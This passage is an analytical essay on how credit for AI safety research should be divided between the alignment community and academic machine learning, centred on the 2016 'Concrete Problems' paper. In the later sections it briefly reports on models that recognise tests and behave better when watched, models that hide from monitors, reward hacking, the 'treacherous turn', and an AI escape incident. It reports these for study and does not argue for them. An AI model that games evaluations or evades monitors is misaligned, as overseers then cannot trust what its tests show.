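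Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. A 2026 genealogy of the field's research directions, compiled from 323 dated events, lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, although papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Grants evidently didn't drive that growth. Salaries at AI companies may have, but they don't appear in a list of grants.

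The genealogy's starting point can also affect who gets credit. It traces RLHF from "Concrete Problems" in 2016 to the experiments of 2017. A history that began with Knox and Stone in 2008, or with the two groups that introduced preference-based learning in 2011, would credit different people. The compiler warns that the number of events recorded for a topic reflects how thoroughly somebody looked, so the charts are a poor basis for ranking contributions.

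Premise 4 has a price, because it also makes the community answerable for any part RLHF played in speeding up AI.

### "It took both, so the credit can't be split"

1. The work needed the methods of academic machine learning and also the alignment community's concern about very capable AI.
2. When a result needs two contributions, nobody can say how much of it is due to each.
3. Many of the people involved belonged to both communities anyway.
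4. So the credit is joint, and nobody can divide it.

The 2016 paper's reference list supports premise 1, because it includes both Shimodaira's work in statistics and Steinhardt's essay on the long-term safety of AI. Hendrycks similarly says that some areas on the 2021 list, such as honest AI, were well known in the alignment community, while others, such as resistance to attacks, were well known in machine learning generally.

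Premise 2 is false as it stands. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. For two parties, A and B, the share of A is

½ × [v(A) + v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is what a party, or the two together, would have achieved. If neither would have achieved anything alone, each gets half. Now suppose that academics alone would have made 60% of the progress and the alignment community alone 10%. The academics' share is then ½ × (60 + 100 − 10), or 75%, and the alignment community's is 25%.

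Working out who deserves the credit would be easy if we knew what machine learning would look like in 2026 had the alignment community never existed, but nobody knows. Two people who disagree about the credit may simply be imagining different versions of a 2026 without that community.

We can often divide credit for work on the five problems without using percentages, because we can usually name the people who proposed a method and the people who got it to work. Similarly, we can name who wrote a song's words and who wrote its tune, even though it makes no sense to ask whether the tune is 60% of the song.

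The overlap in premise 3 is a more serious obstacle. For example, it would be arbitrary to credit Alexander Turner's work on side effects to just one community. Assigning credit separately for each of the five problems works well for people and papers, but only sometimes for communities.

The largest statistical attempt to sort people into communities more objectively is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the study of matters such as bias and accountability. That figure doesn't measure the distance between the alignment community and academic machine learning. All 12 conferences are academic, so the 2,874 papers counted as purely about safety are part of the academic literature, regardless of who wrote them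 or why.

Even the split between safety and ethics is less clear than the 83.1% figure suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work matching keywords from both groups. The study also reports that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups. That share was still 53% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so it is weak evidence that a few people are especially important in connecting safety and ethics.

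The study is also weak evidence about the influence of "Concrete Problems". The researchers drew their safety keywords partly from surveys organised around the paper's five problems, so the papers they found were likely to fit those problems. They also measured co-authorship, which misses some kinds of influence. Christiano, for example, didn't need to write a paper with Knox and Stone to build on their work.

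### "It would have happened anyway"

1. Companies lose customers and lawsuits when their products fail, so they would have looked for safeguards.
2. Older kinds of safety engineering already had suitable ones.
3. Real accidents come from badly run organisations more than from the faults on the 2016 list.
4. Nobody deserves credit for something that would have happened without them.
5. So neither community deserves the credit.

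Different people supply different parts of this argument, and they don't all accept its conclusion. Kasirzadeh comes closest to stating premise 2. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity all build in redundancy, monitor continuously, and pair technical standards with institutions that revise them. Kasirzadeh calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an exception.

The evidence for premise 3 comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which compares three of the 2016 paper's problems with real failures.

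For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes, since companies were using public roads to collect data for their software. In May 2016, six weeks before "Concrete Problems" appeared, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida because its software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior during drives, but rarely did.

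US crash investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash and attributed several contributing factors to the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe slightly overstate this finding when they report that the investigators gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. In the Tesla case, the investigators blamed the driver's overreliance on the automation, among other things. They did not treat the software's mistake as the full explanation in either case.

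Raji and Dobbe's example for side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released customers' ratings with the names removed, researchers showed that they could identify some of the customers, and a lawsuit followed. Raji and Dobbe also point to face recognition, which is built using millions of people's faces, and to the badly paid workers who label data. In these examples the harm comes from making the system, before it takes any action. The people responsible may also know about the harm and go ahead because it falls on somebody else, which is hard to call a well-meaning designer's accident.

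Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built with its Watson system for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law barred Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt when regulators approved a new cancer drug in 2018 based on data from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. This failure to adapt illustrates a real weakness, but it can't be why the project ended, as they suggest it was, because the source they cite for the project's end dates from 2017, the year before the approval.

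They conclude that AI safety researchers focus too much on what a developer controls, such as the reward function, and too little on engineering mistakes and the people affected. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about thirty governments.

The best reply is that an accident can have more than one cause, and removing any of them may prevent it. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman in Tempe, and so would a car that recognised people who cross away from a crosswalk. The car's failure on an unfamiliar sight is distributional shift, which is on the 2016 list but is not one of the three problems Raji and Dobbe examined. Their other cases fall outside the list because Amodei and colleagues deliberately excluded privacy. One can object to that choice, as Raji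 and Dobbe do, but harms that somebody knowingly accepted don't refute a paper about accidents.

Much of Raji and Dobbe's critique still holds despite the reply. They said researchers were ignoring ordinary engineering mistakes, and both the misconfigured connection behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents and the failed shutdown during OpenAI's September escape were mistakes of that kind.

But on balance their cases weaken the claim that neither community deserves credit. Uber had a way to supervise its operators and strong commercial reasons to use it, but seldom did. In a deadlier example from Hendrycks and colleagues, Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Industries do learn from such disasters, and Boeing eventually fixed the aeroplane, but this means that commercial pressure may produce the safeguard only after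 the accident.

AI companies seem no different so far. More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. If commercial need were enough, the companies would already have been using the existing methods.

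Premise 2 is partly right. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, and the first is least privilege, which has been taught in computer security since 1975. The list also includes auditability and the ability to interrupt a system. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the older methods carry over, because people don't write a neural network's rules line by line and can't repair one with a short patch. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also started out crude and improved over decades of failures. They could both be right, but about different safeguards. A sandbox works on a neural network much as it does on any other program. Testing a language model differs from inspecting a bridge, because some models apparently behave better when they notice they are being tested.

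Premise 4 is the weakest. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biology would have had the idea without Darwin, yet nobody denies Darwin credit for it. What would have happened anyway affects how much difference someone made, not whether they did the work. Timing also matters, as Christiano argued in defending RLHF.

### Did the paper cause anything?

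People who apply these arguments to "Concrete Problems" tend to assume that the paper changed what happened next. It might have done so because people read it or because its authors went on to do important things, and it is easy to mistake the effects of the authors' later work for the paper's influence on its readers.

There is decent evidence that people read the paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it early on, as did Joshua Achiam's group. In *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2018), written for the Future of Life Institute, Sodhani called it "still one of the most important pieces on AI safety". Raji and Dobbe, who criticised the paper, organised their objections under its headings and called it a commonly cited taxonomy.

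Citations exaggerate a paper's influence, though. Researchers who cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2026 for the problem of supervising AI smarter than people may know the phrase "scalable oversight" better than the paper. Spreading the phrase is still influence, but it counts as credit for naming the problem and doesn't show who solved it.

The authors' later careers are more impressive than the citations:

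- **Dario Amodei** rose to lead OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.
- **Chris Olah** went from Google to OpenAI in 2018 and then co-founded Anthropic too. He has led research on interpretability at all three companies.
- **Paul Christiano** left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to Transformer, he later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
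- **John Schulman** stayed at OpenAI until 2024, then spent about six months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company, in 2025.
- **Jacob Steinhardt** became a professor at Berkeley, where he was one of Hendrycks's doctoral supervisors. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models.
- **Dan Mané** left Google and co-created SourceCred, software that tries to calculate how much credit each contributor to a project deserves.

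The paper should not get credit for all of this, because several of its authors were already working on AI risk before they wrote it. If the six had never finished it, Amodei would probably still have gone to OpenAI that summer, and the 2017 experiments on human preferences might well have gone ahead. Writing the paper together may have helped them agree on what to do next, but none of the evidence shows whether it did.

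The paper's influence is clearest where others took up one of its specific suggestions. By that standard, its influence is clearer in research on side effects and on detecting unfamiliar data than in RLHF, even though RLHF changed the world far more.

### What the list left out

Another way to separate the paper's influence from its authors' is to look at current laboratory work that falls outside the five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the 2016 list with the one that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It finds that the earlier list focused more directly on alignment and robustness, while the later one also covers monitoring and the wider setting in which people use AI. Comparing both lists with the 2026 Singapore Consensus shows how far the agenda has moved.

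| Topic | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, 2021 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | One of the five | Included, as "proxy gaming" | Included, under how to specify a system's purpose |
| Side effects | One of the five | Included, as "unintended consequences" | Included, under how to specify a system's purpose |
| Scalable oversight | One of the five | No heading, but it suggests ways to check claims people can't check quickly | Included, with checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |
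| Safe exploration | One of the five | No heading | No heading, but it recommends sandboxes for agents |
| Distributional shift | One of the five | Included, under robustness | Included, under robustness |
| Interpretability | A related topic | Tools to find hidden behaviour | A way to verify that a system works as specified |
| Misuse | Set aside as "abuse" | Detecting malicious use | A top priority, above all for cyberattacks and biological weapons |
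| Dangerous capabilities | Absent | Scanning models for abilities nobody expected | A standard part of assessing risk |
| Deception | No heading | Honesty, and models that hide from monitors | Strategic dishonesty, and models that recognise tests |

The omissions mostly follow from how the paper defined an accident. A model that gives a terrorist correct instructions has done its task well, so this doesn't count as an accident under that definition. Tests for dangerous capabilities would also have seemed odd in 2016, when a program that played Atari games could do nothing else. But in 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it, and suggested that large research groups scan their models for unexpected abilities.

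Olah and Christiano, who helped write the paper, did much of the work in two of the areas it left out. Olah helped found modern interpretability research. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and the team behind that test later became METR. Neither man was following the paper's list, so in these areas it makes more sense to credit the people than the text.

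"Concrete Problems" deserves little of the credit for the other two areas, misuse and deception. Safeguards against misuse came mostly from computer security and from the companies' own staff, who had a commercial reason to keep their products from helping criminals. Misuse is therefore the best example for anyone who thinks commercial need would have been enough. The alignment community has its strongest claim to credit on deception, because Bostrom described his "treacherous turn" two years before "Concrete Problems" and long before anyone could test the idea by experiment. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues were still illustrating it with Volkswagen's emissions software and with simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored. Five years later, the Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that models that recognise tests have undermined some real evaluations.

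The new agenda doesn't cover everything Raji and Dobbe wanted, either. It treats a company's internal processes as part of safety and has a chapter on preparing society for failures that nobody prevents. But it concentrates on general-purpose AI and leaves out self-driving cars, so it would cover neither the Tesla crash nor the Uber crash. Its chapter on building safe systems opens with a source much older than the 2016 paper, Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe".
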